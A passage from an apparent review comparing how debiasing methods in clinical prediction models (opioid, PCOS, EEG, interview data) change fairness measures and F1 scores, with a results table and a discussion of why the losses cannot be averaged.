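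| Osagie and colleagues, England, logistic regression | 2,126,413 records | Ethnicity | Combined corrections | Demographic parity ratio 0.99 → 1.00 | Weighted, 0.53 → 0.53 |
| The same, random forest | 2,126,413 records | Ethnicity | Combined corrections | Demographic parity ratio 0.94 → 0.66 | Weighted, 0.77 → 0.70 |
| The same, gradient boosting | 2,126,413 records | Ethnicity | Combined corrections | Demographic parity ratio 0.93 → 0.77 | Weighted, 0.73 → 0.73 |
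| Dang and colleagues | Eight datasets | Several | Seven adjustments after training | Gaps narrower on average with five methods | Lower on average with all seven |
| Criscuolo and colleagues | Seven datasets, 677 to 73,450 records | Several | 12 methods | 11 measures, mixed results | Performance often lower, sometimes barely |
| **Small** | | | | | |
| Osagie and colleagues, PCOS, logistic regression | About 1,200 people | Ethnicity | Combined corrections | Demographic parity ratio 1.31 → 1.05 | Weighted, 0.60 → 0.59 |
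| The same, random forest | About 1,200 people | Ethnicity | Combined corrections | Demographic parity ratio 1.26 → 0.75 | Weighted, 0.80 → 0.66 |
| The same, gradient boosting | About 1,200 people | Ethnicity | Combined corrections | Demographic parity ratio 1.08 → 0.57 | Weighted, 0.65 → 0.72 |
| Jiang and colleagues (2024) | 73 people | Gender, race, education, age | Group thresholds | Equalized odds ratio higher on all four | Macro, lower by 0.06 on average |

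The effect of a debiasing method on F1 varies from one study to another. With group thresholds, F1 fell by 0.06 in the interview study and rose by 0.13 in one of the opioid predictions. Reweighing by race barely lowered F1 in the opioid study, but in the EEG study reweighing lowered it by 0.17 for one network. The starting threshold seems to affect the change in F1 more than the choice of method does.

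There is little evidence on whether one fairness measure lowers F1 more than another. In the opioid study, making detection rates nearly equal across races lowered F1 by less than 0.01 when the number of flags didn't change. In the EEG study, changing labels to equalize prevalence, which targets demographic parity, lowered F1 in all eight comparisons. That fits the theory, since prevalence differed between the sexes in that study, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the measure.

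A small dataset does not reliably mean a larger F1 loss. F1 changes ranged from −0.14 to +0.07 on the PCOS data and from −0.07 to +0.13 on the large datasets. Large datasets more dependably give precise estimates. In the opioid study, the equal opportunity ratios by race for gradient boosting typically varied by only about 0.01 to 0.02 over ten runs.

### Why the losses don't add up to an average

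Averaging the last column of the table would be a mistake because binary, macro and weighted F1 can move in different directions for the same predictions, as the opioid figures showed. The fairness column mixes ratios with differences, and some of the ratios use a fixed reference group while others divide the lowest rate by the highest.

The studies also tested their models differently. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An used a single split and kept all of a patient's encounters on the same side. Wang and colleagues split treatment episodes at random, so a person with several episodes may appear in both the training and the test data. Osagie and colleagues averaged results over five splits, while the interview study and the two broad comparisons used cross-validation.

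Only the diabetes and claims results come with confidence intervals for both F1 and fairness. The opioid study gives standard deviations over repeated runs, which measure variation between runs but not uncertainty about performance on new patients. Osagie and colleagues give neither confidence intervals nor standard deviations. Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the changes in both F1 and the equalized odds ratio, but these come from 100 repetitions of cross-validation on the same 73 people, so they exaggerate the certainty.
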